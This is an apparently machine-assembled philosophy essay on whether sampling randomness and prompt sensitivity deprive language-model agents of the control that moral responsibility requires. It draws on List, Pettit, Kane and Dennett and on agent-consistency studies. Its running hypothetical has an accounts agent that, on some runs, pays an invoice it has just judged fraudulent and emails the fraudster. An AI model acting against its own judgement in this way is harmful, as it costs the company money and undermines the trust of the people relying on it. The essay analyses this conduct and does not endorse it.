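# Randomness, prompt sensitivity and whether an AI agent controls its choices

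## The control condition and two doubts about language-model agents

People usually blame others for doing wrong and give them credit for doing good. Philosophers have long asked what makes someone a proper candidate for blame or credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's overview article *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the usual answer, which has two conditions. The person must have had enough control over the action, and must have known enough about what the action was and what it would lead to. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase meets neither condition.

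The question gets harder when the candidate is not a human being. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit came to it through companies. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, retells Pettit's example of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very bad safety standards, yet nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the harm. Wanting to fill that gap by blaming the company is no evidence that the company is the sort of thing one can blame. As List points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, a hurricane can do enormous damage for which hardly any human being is responsible, and it does not follow that the hurricane is responsible. List and Pettit needed conditions general enough to apply to a person, a company or a machine. List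 has since applied them to AI systems and concluded that whether a given system meets them is an empirical question.

### The three conditions

Pettit set the conditions out in a 2007 article, "Responsibility Incorporated", and he and List reworded them in their book *Group Agency* (2011). The two versions line up:

1. *Value relevance* (2007) or *normative significance* (2011): the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
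2. *Value judgment* or *judgmental capacity*: the agent has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge the value of the options.
3. *Value sensitivity* or *relevant control*: the agent has the control it needs to choose between the options on the basis of those judgements.

The third entry follows the 2007 wording, which is the better statement of the control condition because it explicitly links an agent's judgements to its choices. The 2011 wording, which Dai (2024) quotes in full in *Beyond Personhood*, mentions only "the control required for choosing between the options". Read literally, that is weaker, since an agent might be able to take either option even if its judgements of value had no effect on which one it took. List and Pettit probably did not mean anything so weak. Dai reads the condition as the ability to do something about one's normative judgements.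 When List restated the conditions in 2019, he moved the link between judgement and choice into the definition of a moral agent, which can make normative judgements and let them guide its choices.

The first condition is necessary because there is nothing to blame or praise when a choice makes no difference to anything good or bad, as when a clerk picks one of two identical envelopes. The second condition explains why people do not hold animals responsible. A dog pursues goals but cannot judge that what it is doing is wrong. This condition also excuses people who lack the relevant information through no fault of their own, and List gives the example of someone who has been brainwashed. The third condition excuses people who may know what they ought to do but cannot do it, for instance because of a compulsion.

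In *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, a 2019 lecture handout, Pettit explains the control condition from the blamer's point of view. To criticise someone is to assume that they share the relevant judgements of value and were able to act as those judgements require, "so that a failure is down to you". Without the second assumption, criticism is pointless, like scolding a man for falling when somebody pushed him. That assumption concerns a capacity, and a person who has the capacity but fails to use it on one occasion, out of greed or laziness, is a proper target of blame. So a single choice, good or bad, does not show whether the person had control.

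Pettit does not say what this reason-sensitive control consists in. He assumes that ordinary human beings have it, whatever the right analysis is, and asks whether anything about groups would stop them from having it too. His defence of groups depends on how a higher-level cause can work through lower-level ones. This approach is reasonable, but it provides no test for whether a machine has control. We can only look for features of the machine that seem to defeat control, then ask whether they really do and whether human beings have them too.

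### Causes, accountability and voluntary acts

Something can cause an outcome without being fit to be held responsible for it, as when a hurricane or a faulty valve causes damage. Fitness to be held responsible also differs from accountability, which means having to answer or pay for an outcome. List suggests that society might place some AI systems under strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for any harm the system does even if nobody can establish that they were at fault. Such an owner would be accountable but might be blameless. An agent could also be fit to be held responsible without being accountable. Dai doubts that one could impose any penalty on a language model to shape its later conduct, and treats this as a reason against holding a model responsible. But none of the three conditions involves penalties, and an agent could in principle deserve blame that nobody had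 the means to enforce.

The criminal law's voluntary-act requirement is a weaker test than the control condition. It excludes movements such as those made while sleepwalking or during an epileptic seizure. But someone who deliberately pockets a watch under a compulsion to steal has performed a voluntary act, even if no judgement that theft is wrong could have stopped them.

### What a language-model agent is

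A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the text so far. The software then usually samples, which means it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities for a given text depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. The text the model receives is its prompt, which includes standing instructions from whoever deploys the model (the system prompt), messages from users, and results from any tools the model can call.

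Developers also train most of these models to present a persona, a character with apparent values and dispositions, and the model's output reads as what that character says and does. The persona is not a program separate from the model, and with the same weights, a different system prompt can turn a scrupulous bookkeeper into a flippant one.

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. Software carries out some of the model's outputs as actions, such as sending an email or moving money, and adds the results to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Dai shows how a capable language model could fit List and Pettit's general definition of an agent, which requires states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act on both together. The model's weights and its internal activity on the current text would represent how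 things are. The user's prompt and the later rounds of training that shape the model's conduct would specify how things should be, and the model would act by generating text.

Suppose an agent handles accounts for a mid-sized company. Its system prompt contains instructions to pay genuine invoices on time and to hold doubtful ones for a human colleague to check. An invoice for €18,400 arrives in the name of a regular supplier. The bank details are new, and the sender's address differs from the supplier's by one letter. The agent looks up the supplier's record, finds no notice of a change of bank, and writes in its working notes that the invoice is probably fraudulent and that paying it would be wrong. It must now issue one of two commands, hold or release.

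The first condition is plainly met, since releasing the payment would hand the company's money to a thief. The second is more contested. *Artificial Persons* (2026) credits frontier language models with "considerable normative competence" already, and Dai, who is sceptical of machine responsibility on other grounds, accepts that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgements. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects the whole approach. Keshet holds that responsibility requires intrinsic intentionality, which means having states that are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading, by contrast, is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet argues that language models lack intrinsic intentionality and also cannot take their actions as their own. If that is right, the sentence in the working notes is not a judgement and the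 question of control never arises.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a lower standard. If the best explanation of what a system does has to cite beliefs and goals, that is good evidence that the system has them. The two doubts about control matter mainly to someone who accepts roughly this standard and so grants that the accounts agent has judged the invoice fraudulent. The question is then whether that judgement controls what happens next.

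There is some reason to worry because, as Dai observes, a system may generate a sentence ranking one action above another without enacting either. A chatbot answering questions about imaginary dilemmas has no action to enact. The accounts agent does act, since the software executes its command, but a version of Dai's gap appears within its output. The working notes and the command are separate stretches of tokens, and nothing in the description so far guarantees that the command will agree with the notes.

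### The two arguments

The argument from randomness runs as follows.

1. An agent has control over a choice only if its judgement of the options settles which option it chooses.
2. Under sampling, a language-model agent that makes the same judgement in the same situation will choose one option on some runs and the other option on other runs.
3. So its judgement does not settle the choice.
4. So the agent lacks control over the choice.

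If the accounts agent were restarted a hundred times from the moment it finished its notes, with an identical prompt, it might hold the payment on ninety-six runs and release it on four. (The figures are invented.) All hundred runs share the same weights and the same written judgement that the invoice is probably fraudulent, but they differ in their random draws. List holds that an agent's choice must not be "some sub-agential fluke", such as an uncontrollable reflex or spasm, and a draw from a random-number generator looks like one. The problem seems to affect the ninety-six holds too, because if luck explains the releases, it apparently also explains the holds in part.

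Keshet writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", arguing against the idea that a model's variability might amount to free choice. The argument above makes the stronger claim that randomness takes away control the agent might otherwise have had, so one can accept Keshet's point and still reject the argument.

The argument from sensitivity starts from a different fact about language models.

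1. An agent has control over a choice only if the choice follows the reasons for and against the options.
2. Changes in the wording of a prompt that carry no reason either way can reverse a language-model agent's choice.
3. So something other than reasons controls the choice.
4. So the agent lacks control of the kind that responsibility requires.

Suppose the system prompt labels the two commands 1 and 2, and the agent holds the payment. Someone then relabels them A and B, and the agent releases the payment. The labels have no bearing on whether the invoice is genuine. This case is imaginary, but *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a Royal Society news release posted on Scimex, reports that replacing number labels with letters could change chatbots' choices in moral dilemmas about a car and its occupants. The researchers concluded that chatbots behave in a fundamentally different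 way from beings with moral values.

New labels could cause a reversal like this in two ways. They might change the agent's judgement, so that it now writes that the invoice looks genuine and pays it. Or the agent might still write "probably fraudulent" and then release the money anyway. List reports the objection in something like the first form, as a doubt about whether models that answer differently under different prompts have stable beliefs at all. That puts the second condition in question too, because a verdict that changes with the labels is a poor candidate for a judgement of value. If the agent keeps its judgement but acts against it, the failure is one of control alone.

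The argument from sensitivity does not depend on randomness. A model that always produced its most probable token might still hold the payment under one set of labels and release it under the other. Conversely, a model that ignored every irrelevant change of wording could still give different answers on different runs.

Both arguments start from a premise stronger than anything in Pettit's text. His condition is that the agent be *able* to choose on the basis of its judgements. It does not require that judgement settle every choice, or that only reasons ever sway the agent, and human beings would probably fail a test that strict. A defender of either doubt has to show that control does require this much, or that language-model agents fail a weaker standard that people meet.

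## How sampling makes the same agent act differently in the same situation

The argument from randomness rests on the factual premise that the same judgement in the same situation can lead to different choices on different runs. Anyone can check this by running an agent twice. Interpreting the result is harder, because two runs can differ for several reasons, and sometimes the reason is that the situation was not really the same.

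### From scores to a drawn token

Given a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Logits can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, that the process need not involve any randomness up to this point. The same weights applied to the same text, with the arithmetic done in the same way, give the same logits.

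The software then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every gap.

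Suppose the accounts agent has written "probably fraudulent" in its notes and must now issue a command. Each command is a single token, the model gives "hold" a score of 4 and "release" a score of 1, and every other token scores too low to matter. (Real systems often split a command's name into several tokens, and the choice is then made at the first token that differs.) The chance of "release" is 1/(1 + e^(3/T)), where T is the temperature. At temperature 1 that is about 4.7%, close to the four releases in a hundred imagined earlier. At temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.25%, and at temperature 2 it rises to 18%. The weights, notes and scores are identical in all three cases, and only the temperature, which the agent did not choose, is different.

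The software still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, so this agent would hold the payment every time. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so most software uses greedy decoding at that setting. Greedy decoding can produce repetitive text, which is one reason developers usually sample instead.

To sample, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, takes a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. At temperature 1, "hold" covers the stretch from 0 to about 0.953 and "release" covers the rest, so the agent releases the money if the number is 0.97. At temperature 0.5, "hold" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.9975, so the agent holds the money with the same number.

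Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before drawing one. In top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With *p* set to 0.95 and a temperature of 1, "hold" reaches the threshold alone, so "release" is removed and the agent never pays the thief. At temperature 2, "hold" has only 82%, so "release" stays on the list and keeps its 18%. The cut-off depends only on probability, not on which option is better. If "release" had been the more likely token by the same margin, top-p sampling would have removed the occasional hold.

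### Fifty invoices

If each decision has a 4.7% chance of error and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one release over fifty decisions is 1 − (1 − 0.047)^50, or about 91%. At temperature 0.5, the chance over fifty decisions is about 12%.

Real decisions are not independent in this way. An agent that handles several invoices in one session has its earlier decisions in its prompt, and releasing one doubtful payment may make it more likely to release the next. Invoices also resemble one another. Suppose fifty copies of the same scam arrive, and the model either always catches that kind of scam or always misses it, with a 4.7% chance that it misses this one. The chance of at least one release is then only 4.7%, but if the agent releases one payment, it releases all fifty. The expected number of releases is still a little over two.

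Current agents usually write out some reasoning between reading the invoice and issuing a command, and the software draws each token of that reasoning the same way it draws the command. Much of the chance may therefore enter before the agent has reached a conclusion. The temperature can even change within a single piece of reasoning. *AutoCRAT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts it at sentence ends and similar breaks.

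In an invented example, we restart the agent many times from the moment the invoice arrives, before it has written any notes. On 97% of runs its notes conclude that the invoice is fraudulent, and it then releases the money one time in a thousand. On the other 3% they conclude that the invoice is genuine, and it pays 99% of the time. Overall the agent releases the money on about 3.1% of runs, and about 97% of those releases happen after it has concluded that the invoice is genuine. On those runs the agent acted on its judgement, and it was the judgement that varied. Only the few releases made after the agent has concluded that the invoice is fraudulent fit the premise as the argument states it.

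### How one token changes a course of action

In a chat, a different token often changes only the wording. An agent's software treats the output as an instruction, so a small difference in text can greatly change what happens. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a difference can grow through two nested loops, because each token affects the tokens after it and each action affects the model's next input. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent's output may name either a tool that looks up an order or one that passes the case to a human. In another, an agent writes a database query that selects active accounts on one run and both active and pending accounts on the next.

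On one run, the accounts agent might draw "hold". The software then puts the invoice in a colleague's queue and adds a line to the agent's prompt saying that the payment is awaiting review. The agent writes a short note to the colleague about the changed bank details. On another run, it might draw "release". The bank's system returns a payment reference, and the agent reads that the invoice has been paid, marks it as settled and emails a confirmation to the fraudster's address. After the command, the two runs work from different texts, so a later return to greedy decoding would not make them match again.

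Plenty of differences die out, of course. Notes that read "likely fraudulent" instead of "probably fraudulent" will mostly lead to the same command.

### What has to stay fixed

The numbers that drive sampling come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. Its starting number, the seed, fixes the whole sequence. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt, decoding settings and seed, and their arithmetic agrees exactly, they compute the same probabilities, receive the same draw and pick the same token. This repeats at every step, so they write identical text. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program to demonstrate this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, which should write identical text even though they sample at a temperature of 0.8.

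So if someone restarted the accounts agent a hundred times with the same seed, it would hold the payment a hundred times or release it a hundred times. The mixture of holds and releases appears only when the seed is free to change. One can describe the same agent as following a probability distribution, if the seed is left out of the description, or as a deterministic system, if the seed is included. The randomness is relative to what one holds fixed. (Whether chance of this kind takes away control is a separate question.)

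Fixing the seed is rarely enough to make a deployed agent act the same way in the same situation. Hydari and Iqbal sort agents' variability into six layers, illustrated here with the accounts agent.

| Layer | What might differ between two runs of the accounts agent | What would make the runs match |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The draw picks "release" instead of "hold" | The same settings and seed |
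| Model computation and serving | The scores shift slightly because the server is busier | Control of the hardware, the model version and the way the server groups requests |
| State and context | The search for the supplier's record finds a different document | A saved copy of the whole prompt |
| Parsing and orchestration | The software rejects a badly formed command and asks again | The same software, rules and timing |
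| Tools and environment | The supplier has updated its bank details | Recorded tool results |
| Workflow or business consequence | The thief is paid, or a colleague telephones the supplier | Nothing directly; one can only trace and measure the outcome |

Hydari and Iqbal's distinction between sources and consequences implies that the last layer is a consequence of variation higher up the table. The layers in between affect whether the agent is acting differently in the same situation. If the supplier's record has changed between two runs, the situation is different, and good judgement may require a different command. If the parsing differs, the software can do different things with the same output from the agent. Only the first two layers allow an agent to read the same text in the same circumstances and produce a different command.

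### Why temperature zero does not settle the output

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, was asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

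The same request can produce different text because of how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds, so the scores for one user's request shift very slightly with other people's traffic. When two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one scores higher, and the texts differ from then on.

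Thinking Machines Lab rejects an older explanation that, in this case, the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work. It points out that a graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives the same result to the last bit. The server would also repeat its results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single user can't control the other requests.

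Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, built on this work to offer deterministic output. Operators can therefore eliminate this kind of variation if they run their own servers and accept slower processing.

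For the accounts agent, a gap of 3 between "hold" and "release" is far too wide for a rounding difference to close, so from the same notes, at temperature zero, it would hold every time. The notes themselves are less certain to stay the same, because they may run to hundreds of tokens, with a near-tie possible at any of them, and one changed word early on could lead to a different line of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this problem especially pronounced in models that reason at length before they answer, where small rounding differences in early tokens grew into different chains of thought even under greedy decoding. Changing the number or version of the chips could also alter the responses. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in what a tool returns can also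 lead an agent to a different course of action, even with no sampling at all.

### How often agents differ when a task is repeated

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and emailing them about a changed meeting. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so changes in the environment couldn't explain any differences between runs. The agents averaged 0.87 on a scale where 1 means every run used the same tools in the same order. Agreement on the details they gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, averaged only 0.69, though this measure partly counts the same disagreement again because it also drops when two runs call different tools at the same step. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word. Vague requests produced more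 variation than precise ones, and 60% of the divergences began in the first two steps.

Much of this variation was in details that had no clear link to whether the agent succeeded, and some of it was as trivial as "Alice" versus "alice". Differences in the choice of tools were more serious. Agents completed 90% of tasks correctly where their tool sequences were most consistent, and 61% where they were less consistent. The finding about details may not apply to payments, where a detail can be the recipient's account number.

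Lowering the temperature reduces variation more in some models than in others. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches, at a temperature of 0.7. The average number of different action sequences per question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed a single sequence per question at temperature zero, while GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 and Llama 2.3. The GPT-5 figure may be misleading because GPT-5's interface requires a temperature of 1, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. Mehta's setting perhaps had no effect, which would explain why GPT-5's results hardly changed.

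*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of models, 15 in all, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, with five runs per task. The paper measures consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The accounts agent at temperature 1 would score about 0.82. Consistency was low to modest across all the models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a more capable model has more ways of doing a task. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models don't let users set it, so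 the results for those models can't separate the effects of sampling from those of the server.

These three studies show that agents act differently on identical tasks. None of them separates runs where the action changed after the judgement did from runs where only the action changed, so they don't show how often an agent acts against its own judgement.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. They also ran three smaller open models at temperature zero with the batch problem fixed. Two became more reliable and one less reliable. Each still solved fewer tasks three times out of three than it solved in a typical single attempt, so something besides sampling also varied.

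The GPT-5 agent's chance of success also varied widely between tasks. It succeeded on about 58% of single attempts. Over ten attempts at each task, it solved 36% of tasks every time, 22% never, and the remaining 42% some of the time. If every task had carried the same 58% chance, it would have solved only about 0.4% of them all ten times. An accounts agent that behaved like this would consistently succeed or fail on some invoices, while chance would decide the outcome on others.

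## Whether chance in a choice removes control over it

On some runs, sampling can make the accounts agent pay an invoice it has already judged fraudulent. The argument from randomness also depends on the premise that an agent controls a choice only if its judgement determines which option it takes. Philosophers have debated that premise for decades, because some of them believe that human choices are undetermined too.

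### Replaying a choice

In the free-will debate, libertarians (the term is not political here) hold that people sometimes choose freely, and that they could not if earlier events determined every choice. According to the luck objection, if nothing before a choice determined it, the outcome seems to be a matter of luck, which people do not control.

Peter van Inwagen gave the objection its best-known form in 2000, and Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets it out step by step. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and she lies. Suppose God resets the universe to the moment before her choice and lets events run again, many times over. Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, so the share of lies seems to be settling at about 30%. The argument then runs:

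1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the share of lies over many replays would almost certainly settle at some number.
2. If it would, then her lying had that number as its objective probability before she chose, on the original occasion as well as in the replays.
3. An act with a definite objective probability beforehand is like the toss of a biased coin, and so is not free.
4. So Alice's lie was not free.

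Buchak rejects the first step. The law of large numbers, which predicts that a share will settle, applies only to events that already have a fixed probability, and whether Alice's choice has one is the point in dispute. She might lie once, tell the truth nine times, lie ninety times, tell the truth nine hundred times, and so on. The share of lies would then swing between roughly 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, defends the thought experiment against Buchak.

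Buchak's defence does not work for a language-model agent, because sampling gives the agent's command a definite probability, and the share of holds settles over many restarts from identical notes. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would count as exercises of free will. The accounts agent's command is openly randomised, so whether the agent controls it depends on whether a definite chance of acting otherwise rules out control.

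Read strictly, van Inwagen's case does not apply to this agent, because a God who reset the universe exactly would also reset the pseudo-random number generator, and the agent would issue the same command every time. A critic can repair the case by resetting only the agent's notes, its instructions and what it has looked up, while the generator keeps running. The complaint is then that a number that has nothing to do with the invoice determines whether the payment goes out. This is a better complaint than the original because it still applies if the whole machine is deterministic.

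### Kane and Dennett on chance

Robert Kane accepts that chance affects some free choices but denies that this removes the agent's control over them. In his main example, retold in Cogley's *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism* (2015), a businesswoman named Anne is hurrying to a meeting that could help her career when she comes across an assault. She is torn between stopping to help and going on. Whichever she does, she will do it willingly, for her own reasons, and without coercion. In later work Kane adds that she is trying to make both choices at once, so either way she succeeds at something she was trying to do. He compares her to a man who hits a glass tabletop to shatter it. The man may well be responsible for breaking the glass even if it was a matter of chance whether it would break.

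The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* reports that Kane also appeals to endorsement, because people generally endorse the choice when an effort like Anne's succeeds. But approving of a choice afterwards cannot give anyone control over it. Endorsement would be especially weak evidence of control in a language-model agent, which might write an equally fluent defence of whichever command it had just issued.

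Alfred Mele does not think that luck rules out responsibility, but he argues that Kane has not answered the objection from luck. Suppose two Annes are exactly alike until the moment of choice, when one stops and the other walks on. Nothing about them beforehand explains the difference, so it looks like luck. Kane replies that efforts of will are indeterminate, like the position of a subatomic particle, so no two can be exactly the same. Mele answers that the objection is just as strong if the two Annes are only as alike as they can be. In the tabletop example, the man breaks the glass freely because he freely tried to break it, so Kane still has to explain what makes Anne's efforts free.

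In the 1978 essay *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, Daniel Dennett places chance before the decision, in which considerations occur to the agent. He imagines Jones, who has a week to decide between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore. She accepts Swarthmore on the basis of six considerations, then thinks of a seventh after the phone call and realises that it would have changed her mind. If it was undetermined which considerations would occur to her in time, even someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences could not have predicted her decision, yet she made it by weighing reasons. Dennett calls the source of such thoughts a "consideration-generator", in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?* The generator's output is partly random, the agent discards whatever seems irrelevant, and the rest enters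 her reasoning.

Mele develops a view of this kind, on which chance may affect which beliefs come to mind, but the resulting judgement determines the decision. He argues that this reduces the agent's control over the decision only slightly, if at all. One objection is that Jones's decision was not up to her, because it was determined by thoughts whose occurrence was not up to her. This objection should worry people who think determinism rules out free will, since the same reasoning implies that no decision in a deterministic world is up to the agent. List and Pettit's condition requires only that the agent can choose on the basis of its judgements, as Jones did.

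### Three places where chance can enter

Chance can affect which considerations come up in the accounts agent's reasoning. On one run the agent writes in its notes that the sender's address is one letter off. On another it dwells on the supplier's long history of genuine invoices, never compares the addresses, concludes that the invoice is genuine and pays it. The second run is like Jones's decision, because the agent did what it judged right but its judgement was wrong. An agent that often forgot to compare addresses might be unfit to judge invoices, but that would be a failure of understanding or evidence, and the agent would still control what it does with its judgements.

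Dennett's model also requires something that sifts the considerations, and in a language model the same sampling produces both the considerations and the verdict on them. McCall and Lowe object that van Inwagen's replay puts all the indeterminism in a single act of choice, when deliberation may be indeterministic from start to finish, as token-by-token sampling is. One could test whether the agent sifts the considerations by restarting it 1,000 times just before it writes its verdict, with the considerations already in its notes. If the notes list a misspelt address and a changed bank account, and the verdict is "fraudulent" 998 times, the considerations evidently matter. If it is "fraudulent" only 550 times, it is doubtful whether the agent has judged anything.

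Chance can also break a tie. Dennett's example is a shopper who wants a can of tomato soup and faces several hundred identical cans. The accounts agent faces a similar choice when it holds the invoice and must send it to one of two colleagues who are equally free to check it. The agent's judgement covers everything that matters, and picking a colleague at random does not weaken that judgement. Dennett suggests that people may settle many details of timing and style at random without making their actions less intelligible.

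Kane's cases are harder because the tied options differ in ways that matter. Suppose the company has cash today for only one of two genuine invoices. One is from a small supplier that may otherwise miss its payroll, and the other is from a supplier the company has promised to pay by tonight. The agent writes that it cannot rank them and that paying either is better than paying neither, and the draw selects the small supplier. Cogley reports Markus Schlosser's objection to Kane that an agent in this position has no power to select one option rather than the other. That is true of the accounts agent, but the draw did not override its judgement, which favoured neither supplier. The agent can answer for paying one supplier and leaving the other to wait, though it deserves no special credit for helping the smaller one.

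The remaining possibility is that chance comes between the judgement and the choice, so that the agent finishes its notes, concludes that paying would be wrong, and then issues "release". Cogley explains why this case is different by comparing Anne with two other people. Jan judges that helping the victim is far better than going to her meeting, and has resolved to help in such situations. Stan judges as Jan does, and he stops in 978 replays and walks on in 22. Jan stops in only about half of hers, as Anne does. Cogley argues that Jan nevertheless has much less control than Anne, because Anne is torn and Jan is not. A fifty-fifty record can therefore be harmless or alarming, depending on what the agent had concluded.

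### How reliable control has to be

Suppose two AI agents that handle accounts are each restarted 1,000 times from the same finished notes, which say that an invoice is probably fraudulent and that paying it would be wrong. Suppose also that one agent withholds payment in 999 replays and the other in 600. If control requires judgement to settle the choice, both agents lack control equally, which is hard to believe. By the same standard, a person who would press the wrong button once in a thousand times lacks control over the other 999 presses.

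Some philosophers defend a standard of this kind for free will. In *Rolling back the Rollback Argument*, Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) argue that real probabilities are incompatible with the sort of control that can ensure free actions are not a matter of chance. They may be right about that sort of control, but List and Pettit's condition is less demanding, because an agent can have the ability to act on its judgement without being certain to do so.

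An agent that does what it judged right has succeeded, and a small risk of failure does not make the success an accident. Kane's tabletop example illustrates this, though it does not rescue his own theory. The point helps with the remaining worry that if luck explains the one release, it also helps explain the 999 holds. Cogley discusses a related case from John Martin Fischer, in which a woman is responsible for choosing to raise her hand. The case then adds a machine that does nothing half the time and otherwise stimulates her brain so that she refrains. When the machine does nothing, she seems as responsible as before.

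Fischer's case would overstate the control of the agent that holds the invoice in 600 replays, because it suggests full control on every run that turns out well. His machine did nothing on some runs, and those runs can be identified. The accounts agent's command goes through the draw every time, so the draw plays a part in every run. A better measure of its control is how much its judgement changes the odds of a hold. Finding that out requires a second set of replays, starting from notes that conclude the invoice is genuine.

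| Agent | Holds after judging the invoice fraudulent | Holds after judging it genuine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8 points |
| Unreliable | 600 in 1,000 | 400 in 1,000 | 20 points |
| Stuck | 999 in 1,000 | 999 in 1,000 | none |

The stuck agent stops the thief as dependably as the reliable one, but its judgement has no effect on what it does. A good record on fraudulent invoices is therefore not enough for control. (List's test for causal control likewise asks what the agent would have done without the mental state in question.)

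Cogley measures control by how closely the share of replays in which an agent takes an option matches the strength of its commitment to that option. This gives the right answer about Jan but the wrong answer in other cases. An agent that is 70% sure an invoice is fraudulent, and regards a wrong payment as much worse than a short delay, should hold the payment every time. Holding it in only 700 of 1,000 replays would be a failure. A torn agent also would not lose control if it always paid whichever supplier came first in the alphabet. Control depends on whether the agent does what it concluded it should do, where it reached a conclusion. Cogley writes on behalf of libertarians and so cannot grant full control to someone who would act the same way in every replay. List and Pettit's condition does not require that restriction.

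The two agents differ greatly in reliability, though no particular figure marks the point where control begins. If each draw is independent, the reliable agent has about a 5% chance of releasing any payments across fifty fraudulent invoices. The unreliable agent is expected to release twenty. If a human clerk paid twenty invoices that he had just marked as fraudulent, his employer would suspect that he had a serious disorder or was taking a share of the money.

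Whether the unreliable agent is to blame also depends on the pattern of its failures. Jan walks past the victim because part of her wants a promotion, and people do blame the weak-willed. If the agent's releases cluster just before payment deadlines, perhaps its instruction to pay on time is competing with its judgement, and the comparison with Jan is fair. If the releases are scattered evenly, no motive explains any of them, and blaming the agent for one would be like blaming someone for a twitch.

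We cannot replay a human choice to compare people with agents, because a person who faces the same choice twice remembers the first time and may be tired or bored by the second. The nearest substitute is to ask the same question again later in an experiment. Psychologists and economists who do this with pairs of gambles have long found that people often reverse their answers, mostly when the gambles are close in value and seldom when one is plainly better. This supports a tolerant standard for close calls, but it does not excuse the unreliable agent, which wavers over a case described as settled in its own notes. These experiments also do not show how often people act against a judgement they have just reached, which would be the right comparison.

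### Sampling and choosing

Keshet would say that none of this makes the accounts agent a chooser. In Keshet's view, a model that draws from a learned distribution has not deliberated, evaluated the alternatives or committed itself to one of them, even if its results are dependable.

Keshet is surely right that randomness does not create agency, since wiring a thermostat to a pair of dice would not give it choices. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell's 2025 defence of libertarian free will, similarly argues that indeterminism cannot make a living agent's exercise of its powers any more up to the agent.

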